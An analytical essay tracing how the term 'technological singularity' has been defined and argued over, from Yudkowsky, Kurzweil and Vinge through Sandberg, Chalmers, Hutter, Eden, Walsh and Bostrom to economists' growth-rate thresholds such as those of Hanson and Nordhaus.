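Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI researcher, saw the singularity as something to build. His essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first published in 1996, included the arithmetic of Solomonoff's model, in which computers double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. Hanson quoted the passage in the 1998 discussion and objected that doubling the number of people in hardware research wouldn't halve the time each improvement takes. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought.

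His commentary on Vinge went well beyond forecasting. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. His T-shirts carried the words "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than us at discovering what is truly good and bringing it about, so anyone who wanted the good should want the superintelligence first. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if there is no moral truth to discover. In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues preserve, he expected the singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to need less than five years.

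Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge said that he felt strong sympathy with this argument but distrusted the feeling. He noted that many successful ideologies have drawn their power from this combination, whether or not their claims were true.

In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which treated singularitarians as people who work towards the singularity. He also helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a plan to bring about the singularity quickly. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making AI friendly. He still expected much the same mechanism. His plan changed because he had dropped an assumption about morality that had never been part of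 the definition of the singularity.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil reached a much larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition includes no limit to prediction. He also defined a singularitarian in less demanding terms than Yudkowsky, as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

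Kurzweil's mechanism is the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of technology supplies tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Progress in any single technology follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as the technology reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argued that a new technology then takes over. In computing, mechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Together, the successive S-curves form an exponential curve. He also argued that the exponential growth rate itself rises, because success attracts more money and researchers.

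The main chart shows how many calculations per second 1,000 dollars would buy at different dates since about 1900. Each step up its logarithmic vertical scale multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount, so ordinary exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards because, by his account, the doubling time fell from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by its end.

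Kurzweil got the date of 2045 by extending this curve. He estimated that imitating a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains take 10²⁶. He expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times 1,000 dollars, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. He chose this threshold for the singularity because he considered the change profound enough. On his own curve, a threshold of a million times would have put the singularity about seven years earlier.

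David Honigmann, who reviewed the 2024 sequel for the Spectator, reports that one dollar bought about 12 million calculations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion when he wrote. That 4,000-fold improvement is impressive, but it means one doubling about every nineteen months, slower than the one-year doubling Kurzweil had already claimed. If this pace continued until 2045, 1,000 dollars would buy around 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, roughly 200 million times less than the forecast requires, though the exact shortfall depends on which chips and prices one uses. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially so far, but these figures don't show the extra acceleration that the 2045 date relied on.

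Kurzweil described life after the singularity in detail. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair the body and connect the brain to computers, and people could put off death indefinitely. Most human thinking would take place outside the biological brain, and there would be no clear distinction between person and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. This social content mostly concerns individual bodies and minds. It also implies that individuals should plan to stay healthy until the technology arrives.

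In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his main dates of 2029 for AI that matches people and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 we will multiply our effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence we have created. It adds that in 2010 he rated his past predictions 86% accurate, although some independent estimates were much lower. In a hostile review, *The many and the singularity*, Hawkins says he thinks Kurzweil gloats about the earlier book in the sequel. Honigmann regards the sequel's claims about social effects as more contested than its claims about computing.

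### Choosing what to plot

Kurzweil also charted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that evolution and technology have been accelerating together for billions of years. Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that Kurzweil had picked milestones to fit the line. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of milestones that other people and institutions had drawn up, and found much the same line.

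This fairly answers the charge that he picked the points himself, but all the lists could still share a bias, because people tend to record recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, and one from last year. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian with the same habit in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000. The axes also help produce the line, because the gap after a past milestone can't exceed the time since it occurred, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Taken literally, the line also implies infinitely many milestones before the day someone draws it, so it gives no support to 2045 in particular.

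The computing chart is much stronger evidence, because its points are prices and speeds that anyone can look up. It leaves open what else follows the same curve. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil at a conference in 2008. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan, a science journalist, replied that he saw little or no progress on cancer, schizophrenia or the question of how brains make minds. He understated the progress on cancer, since death rates from it in the United States had been falling since the early 1990s. But they had fallen by only a percent or two a year, far more slowly than the price of computing.

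The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, understood Kurzweil to be predicting an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, and treated Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the key to the argument. He republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) in October, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He used AI as a search tool to find the piece, and was surprised that it dated from 2005. The part he considers most relevant now concerns the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is e, the amount of computing that people buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −e, and total spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − e. Suppose that the price halves twenty times, so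 that computing becomes about a million times cheaper:

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 260,000 times as much | a quarter |
| 1.0 | 1 million times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 4 million times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1 billion times as much | 1,000 times as much |

When Quiggin (2026) posted the review yet again, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy stayed roughly constant. Kurzweil's chart could therefore be entirely correct while computing remained a modest part of the economy. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would change this, because AI would then grow until it took over the economy. He finds it a bit more plausible at present that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics,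 and leave others largely as they were, but he says that nobody can be sure. This conclusion is more cautious than his subtitle, and more useful, because economists can measure whether spending on computing rises or falls as it gets cheaper.

### Dates without foresight

Vinge says nobody can foresee life after the singularity, whereas Kurzweil describes it. They disagree less about what comes before. Like Kurzweil, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, supposed that computing would keep improving exponentially for decades, and expected the most important result to be intellect beyond that of present-day humans. Vinge's limit to prediction doesn't rule out predicting when the singularity will arrive, and Vinge (2010) stood by his window of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

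Kurzweil took up the image of the event horizon but thought that abstract reasoning could tell us something about life after the singularity, just as physicists can say a good deal about the inside of a black hole although nobody has been there. However, physicists rely on equations they have tested outside black holes, and there is no comparable theory of what people do when their abilities grow a billionfold. At best, Kurzweil's curve predicts how much computing power there will be. To describe how people will live, he has to assume that people with vastly greater minds will still want health, long life and new experiences, much as people did in 2005.

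Vinge considered the same happy outcome in 1993 and doubted that assumption. He argued that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. The merger Kurzweil expects could well make the new world intelligible to those who merge, but that doesn't help anyone who has to plan before it happens.

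Readers didn't always notice the conflict. Hot Air's *Is The Singularity Here?* (2026) reprints part of a Wall Street Journal review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. The reviewer defined the singularity as the time when technology has changed society so much that today's predictions are likely to be "very, very wide of the mark". This is Vinge's definition, although Kurzweil's book predicts what people's blood will contain in the 2040s.

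## Attempts to sort the meanings and fix one definition, 2007 to 2016

By 2007, people often mixed up definitions of the singularity, as the reviewer who gave Kurzweil's book Vinge's definition had done. They talked as if smooth curves, unforeseeable futures and self-improving machines were one idea. Yudkowsky, who had set out to build the singularity a decade earlier, complained that they had mashed everything into "Singularity paste".

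### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, separated the ideas again. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
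| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being as intelligent, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds more intelligent than ours can use their intelligence to improve intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so ability surges until it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

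The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Somebody who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 is making a prediction that the strong event horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace when much faster minds are doing the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong event horizon and explosion claims conflict too, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. If the world after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that their ability will surge until it reaches physical limits.

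Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, but even a weak player could predict that it would win. The example therefore supports a limit on predicting particular actions, not the absolute limit in the strong claim.

Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion borrows from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom splits more than one other on average. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads to 0.9 further improvements. One improvement then leads to a total of ten, including the first, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the hundredth round alone brings nearly 14,000. Good's argument depends on this number, but he didn't estimate it. Yudkowsky goes further by saying that it must be more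 than one, though he doesn't estimate it here either.

Yudkowsky lists himself in the third school, so he was not a neutral judge, but he made a useful objection to an older definition, which put the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He said this was only a definition, without premises or consequences, and gave no reason to care about the moment. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) later organised the subject entirely around claims that need arguments: that an explosion will happen, that the resulting machines will be unfriendly, and that all this is inevitable. Only the first claim describes a mechanism, while the other two concern what happens to people and whether they can do anything about it.

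### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cast the net wider. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change, or exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match
- self-improving technology, where better technology makes it quicker to develop more
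- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, such as a world in which AI or posthumans succeed humanity
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection brings larger rewards and more instability until there is a crisis
- an inflexion point, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down
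- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, consider plausible

Sandberg agreed with Yudkowsky about the three main groups. Among the less popular meanings, a complexity disaster needs no AI, and an inflexion point is close to the opposite of an explosion. He reports that David LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and found that they centred on 1925. If a singularity is an inflexion point, the one in physics happened a century ago. The word can also describe a local or global change, fast or slow, from a single machine that takes off in a week to a whole economy that changes over generations.

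Sandberg mainly wanted to know what the models behind these meanings assume. In the simplest model, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. If people hardly notice differences between systems far below their own level, the machines will seem to stand still for decades and then suddenly overtake everyone, even though their progress never accelerated.

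Solomonoff's own model is more detailed than the version in which computers double their speed at ever shorter intervals. It tracks the size C of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. Spending on AI, R, buys machines according to the computing power per dollar, x, which improves faster as the community grows:

dC/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = A·C

Suppose C and x both start at 1, and the constant A is such that the original community would double x every four years. If R is 1, spending at first adds machines equivalent to the whole community each year, and C becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of the spending this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long. These times are counted from when machines can do research about as well as people,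 and the model doesn't predict when that will be.

Other results depend on details that no data could settle. Sandberg, following the roboticist Hans Moravec, compares two equations for the growth of knowledge X:

dX/dt = X·(1 + log X)

dX/dt = X·(1 + (log X)²)

If X starts at 1, the first equation is ahead at time 1, with 5.6 against 4.7. At time 1.5, the first gives 33 and the second gives 1.3 million. The second becomes infinite at about time 1.57, while the first always stays finite.

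Some economists chose equations in which knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rejected any model in which it does, because that is impossible. Sandberg replied that a model can describe present growth well even if it doesn't hold forever. That isn't a reason to trust any particular model, so he judged models by how well they fit the past.

The fits to historical data were often weak. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins's formula for the dates of fundamental changes in human thought converges on 2053 but rests on five data points. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, called the usefulness of such fits debatable.

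The prediction horizon had little mathematical support. Sandberg describes one model, by Kay Hamacher, in which prices and quantities repeatedly adjust to each other. Small uncertainties can grow exponentially and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, much as they do with the weather. The model contains no superhuman minds, so this kind of horizon could exist in any century.

Sandberg's firmest conclusion was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Growth would probably also become extremely fast if people could cheaply copy skilled minds, whether artificial or human. However, he found a notable lack of models of an intelligence explosion. He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. Solomonoff's equations, for example, include the number of researchers but not increases in each researcher's intelligence.

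### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion precisely enough for people to say which step they rejected, though he didn't supply a growth model. He noted that some people used "singularity" loosely for unpredictable technological change, and others strictly for speed and intelligence that become infinite. He used it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

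In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as they are beyond a mouse. Leaving aside what he calls defeaters, the argument is:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
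4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It might be a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion almost trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to go on. So his argument is about what we and our successors could build, and whether anyone builds it is partly a political question.

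Chalmers supported the first premise with two arguments. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument because intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it fails almost everywhere else. Its success on Earth may therefore be little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers later decided to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument.

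The second premise requires a method that people can extend. Chalmers gives ordinary reproduction as an example of a method that can't be extended, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. He expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible.

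The third premise describes Good's explosion. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as a gain of at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink toward zero.

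This is correct, but the argument then depends on whether AI systems could keep taking steps of that size. If superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching it takes 49 successive generations. Chalmers's main evidence that the gains might not shrink is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He thinks they differed fairly little in design ability, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. That makes a few large steps more plausible, but it isn't much evidence that the gains would continue for 49 generations.

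The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them by comparison with people and mice, but it doesn't say what intelligence is. Chalmers tried to show that this doesn't matter because his argument doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. The argument requires only that some capacity, such as programming ability, improves the ability to create systems with more of that capacity. Anything that correlates with programming ability will then increase with it.

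This version of the argument makes it clearer what would grow explosively. Better programming might lead to progress in science but might not lead to happiness, although a better designer could perhaps create happier systems. Chalmers also suggests that some measures of intelligence would correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with the capacity for wisdom. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still expect the new minds to be no wiser than we are.

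He considered four outcomes for people: extinction, isolation from the new minds, life as their inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He preferred the last, which in the long run would probably mean moving human minds onto computers. He also recommended going slowly, for example by giving the first systems a strong dislike of creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He doubted that competitors would show such restraint. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build such systems first.

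Other writers contributed 26 articles in response. Chalmers counted about fifteen that endorsed a singularity or treated it sympathetically, and about ten that were sceptical. Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his premises in detail.

### An explosion that nobody notices

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher and one of the four wholehearted supporters, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper but thought it didn't explain what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, perhaps starting with scans of human brains, and asks who would observe the explosion.

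Suppose that better computers run the whole virtual world a thousand times faster. The insiders think faster, but everything around them speeds up equally, so their lives feel the same. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. People outside could record the activity inside and replay it in slow motion for a while, but eventually they would fall too far behind. They might not recognise the activity as intelligent, because data compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

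Intelligence that is hard to recognise could still have obvious effects. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. In an outward explosion, people outside would compete with the software minds for resources, try to flee, and eventually run out of places to go. They might not be able to tell whether those minds were still becoming more intelligent, but they would be certain that human affairs as we know them could not continue. In this case, the event would be easier to identify using Ulam's vague sentence than a definition based on intelligence.

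Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed a score between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to simpler environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Real systems could keep getting closer to that score, but this might not count as an explosion.

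The choice of scale alone can even create a singularity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score I rises steadily towards 1, the score of perfect play. If someone measures it by 1/(1 − I) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the measure grows towards infinity, although the program's games are the same on either scale.

His account of this society is bleaker than Kurzweil's. He expects many agents to compete for computing resources. Those that most want resources will tend to acquire them and spread, until nearly all the agents left are of this kind. They might limit their hostility when conflict hurts both sides, as countries sometimes do, and the result would be neither heaven nor hell. He thinks a more cooperative society is possible but might require a single world government and severe limits on privacy and freedom.

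Hutter predicts that the value of an individual life would fall long before any singularity, because software minds would be easy to copy. People might take fatal risks for fun if they could be restored from the previous day's backup. He says governments will stop paying his salary when a digital version of him can do the same research essentially for free. He suggests that it may even become ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or delete minds when they are abundant.

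This confuses what a life costs to replace with what it is worth. A mind that can suffer doesn't suffer less because copies of it exist, and it is strange to infer that deleting it would be acceptable because deletion would be cheap. Hutter's prediction about behaviour is more convincing, since people often treat cheap things carelessly. But he admits that copyright laws or a worldwide system of copy protection could keep copying expensive. The fall in value would then depend on who controlled the copying as well as on the technology.

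### Eden's common core

Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, began his inquiry because critics and supporters didn't seem to be discussing the same thing. He organised conference tracks on the singularity in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. No participant argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but the main conclusion was that a proper debate hadn't happened yet. He and three other editors then invited experts with opposing views to write essays, and known critics to write short rebuttals, for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, published in 2013.

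In the volume's overview, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, is more specific. He concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three features in common:

- acceleration, in some measure such as intelligence, computing power or economic output
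- discontinuity, or a turning point in human history
- superintelligence, which makes ordinary measures such as IQ useless

He also finds that the word covers two scenarios. In one, the superintelligence is artificial and becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, intelligence amplification (IA) turns people into superintelligent posthumans, who overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix up the two.

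The common core fits some accounts badly. Eden treats Ulam's sentence as the canonical statement of discontinuity, but it does not mention superintelligence. In a chapter of the 2013 volume itself, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion but do not assume that progress in AI will accelerate.

The physicist Eric Chaisson, another contributor, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but rejected discontinuity. He measured complexity by the energy that passes through each kilogram of a system every second, and found that this rate has risen from galaxies to living things to technology. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a resting person about 1.4 and a human brain about 14. Chaisson regarded superintelligence as the next step in this process and saw no reason to consider it more important than earlier ones.

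Eden thinks this is a powerful counterargument. It seems weaker to me, or at least aimed at something else, because an event can be ordinary in the history of the universe and still end life as people know it. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs was ordinary by the standards of the solar system. The measure also has little to do with what people care about. A car at full power, for example, uses more energy per kilogram than a brain does. Chaisson's argument does count against some enthusiasts' claims that the singularity is unique in cosmic history.

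Even if the core fitted every account, it wouldn't settle the dispute, because it omits by design what divides the two scenarios. Someone who expects machines to replace us and someone who expects to become posthuman can agree that there will be acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but disagree about whether to slow the research, who is in danger, and whether there will be any people left. Part of the disagreement is also about the meaning of "discontinuity", which Eden uses for a turning point in history, the failure of existing measures of intelligence, and an event horizon that nobody can see beyond. Any of these could happen without the others.

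Eden's division into AI and IA is more useful than the core, but it is too tidy. Chalmers counts a person with brain implants as an artificial system, and as AI+ if the person is intelligent enough, so his argument covers parts of both scenarios. Brain simulations don't fit neatly on either side. IA also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as Vinge had already recognised. Eden warns that any superintelligence, including a posthuman one, might be as indifferent to ordinary humans as we are to the animals we farm. If he is right, people who remain unenhanced would have reason to worry about both scenarios, because how these minds treat much less intelligent people matters more to them than whether the minds started out as human.

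### Walsh's objections

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that there would be a singularity.

Walsh first quibbles that this is not a mathematical singularity, because exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. He is right, but that doesn't make the forecast any less likely. Sandberg had already complained that the name led people to dismiss the idea as physically impossible. Walsh's other quibble, that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, matters more. In chess ratings, for example, every 100 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a program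 that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds.

Walsh then gives six arguments, some of which count more against careless versions of the singularity than against Chalmers's. He says a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, but Vinge had made much the same point, and Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. Walsh also argues that physics, or the nature of complex systems, may limit intelligence, and that even exponentially better computers can't solve certain problems. Such problems exist, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that can solve everything. For example, computers easily beat every human player at chess, even though none can work out perfect play.

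Walsh is more persuasive when he asks why human intelligence should be a special threshold. The usual answer is that people are intelligent enough to design AI. He replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because we might build a superhuman machine that still isn't good enough to start a runaway process.

Walsh considers one of his strongest arguments to be that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but the systems hadn't used these abilities to improve deep learning. Walsh directs this at Chalmers's claim that, after creating AI by machine learning, "we" would soon be able to improve the algorithm. Since "we" there means people, the objection applies instead to the next step, where AI+ has to design its successor. Chalmers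 had listed a weak link between intelligence and design ability as one way in which that step might fail. Walsh's evidence is also out of date, because AI systems now contribute to AI research, as in the weak loops described earlier, although this doesn't show that the gains will keep growing.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is close to McDermott's point about ever smaller gains. He adds Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's suggestion that science has a "complexity brake", because the more deeply researchers understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to progress further. Even exponential improvement in AI could then slow down, because the remaining problems would become harder even faster. Chalmers had partly answered this kind of argument in 2010, saying that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same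 effects as an intelligence explosion.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later published a point-by-point reply to Walsh. He reached similar conclusions but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. They disagree less than their titles suggest, and part of the disagreement comes from the definition. If the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, as in one of Sandberg's nine meanings, then Walsh was predicting one between 2046 and 2056. He doubted only the runaway growth. Without it, he thought, people might have to do much of the painful work of programming a superhuman machine themselves, and the effects on society could be less dramatic. He still wanted planning to start at once, because even limited AI would change work and war.

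### Bostrom drops the word

By then, Bostrom had stopped using the term. Near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that people had used "singularity" in too many confused senses, and that it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia. Most of this was irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred to write about superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon had also been wary of the word, because the public associated it with claims they didn't want to defend.

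The change made it easier to dispute one claim at a time. Walsh, for example, could accept superintelligence and reject the intelligence explosion without anyone having to decide whether he believed in the singularity. Bostrom could treat the speed of the transition as a separate question and consider transitions lasting days, months or decades, whether or not a slow one counted as a singularity. His readers could take the risk seriously without defending Kurzweil's dates or Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity was unpredictable.

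But "superintelligence" describes a kind of mind and "intelligence explosion" describes a process, and neither term refers to people. Ulam's phrase was originally about human affairs. Bostrom wrote at length in his book about what might happen to humanity, but a person can now use both terms correctly without having thought about that. The new terms also don't cover singularities without superintelligence, such as a crisis in an economy that has become too complex.

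The word "singularity" nevertheless remained in use. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) treats Bostrom's book and Chalmers's paper as leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis that self-improving artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad's definition also includes a discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with those agents. Thorstad argues that the two defences don't overcome the case against the hypothesis's assumptions about growth.

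## Definitions that can be measured: economists, surveys and AI companies

Bostrom replaced "singularity" with more specific words. Economists, survey researchers and AI companies have mostly replaced it with thresholds, such as a rate of economic growth or a pace of research. A threshold lets people check whether the event has happened. But people tend to set thresholds for things they can count, and it is much easier to count output or lines of code than to work out who has gained power.

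### Growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for earlier events of this kind in economic history. He found that two million years of world output fit well into three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he put the doubling times at roughly 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. On this view, farming and industry each began with a singularity, and the next singularity would be a jump to a fourth period.

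By these figures, the economy grew about 280 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 60 times faster again under industry. Another speedup of 60 to 280 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. If the industrial mode also lasts until the economy has grown by a factor of a few hundred, it will last eight or nine doublings, or about 130 years at the industrial rate, so it should be approaching its end.

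Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, a fair caution since there have been only two jumps. The forecast also depends heavily on the details, and Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years, whereas in the 2000 paper he suggested days. The early data are also weak, because Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had extended the output figures backwards using population estimates.

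It isn't clear that there were jumps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That looks more like the steadily rising growth rate of a hyperbola. But the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that has taken longer, which fits a settled growth mode better.

Both accounts measure total output, whoever receives it. Under hunting and farming, population grew almost as fast as output, so the average person hardly became richer. If the workers in a fourth mode were machines or copied minds, output could double every month without the people alive today getting any of it.

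### Growth of 20% a year

Other writers set a lower threshold. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* cites Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 20%, output doubles in less than four years. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the singularity as growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. This definition would be hard to test because it gives no figure and economists' intuitions differ.

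Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, chose 20% annual growth as the threshold and worked out what signs should appear before the economy reaches it. He argued that cheap computing doesn't speed up the whole economy by itself, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily producers can substitute computers and software for these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, computers and software take a growing share of spending on inputs as they improve, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, their share shrinks, and further improvements eventually make almost no difference.

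In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth looks ordinary for decades and goes off the chart after about 70 years. Nordhaus then applied six tests to the American economy, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015:

| What a coming singularity should involve | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity close to 1 |
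| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets form a rising share of capital | Yes, but they are more than a century from 80% |
| Productivity gains missing from the figures for computing show up in other industries | No |

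The 80% mark comes from the simulation, where growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches that level.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests are good evidence that it hadn't begun by 2015, but weak evidence about how far away it was. He got his dates by extending recent trends at a steady rate, which assumes no acceleration. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with newer data.

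An economy could meet the 20% growth threshold under very different distributions of income. By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which computers can fully replace unskilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computers, while skilled wages soar. If computers replace doctors and teachers instead, professionals compete for unskilled jobs and wages become more equal. He treated the distribution of capital income as a matter of politics, taxes and inheritance.

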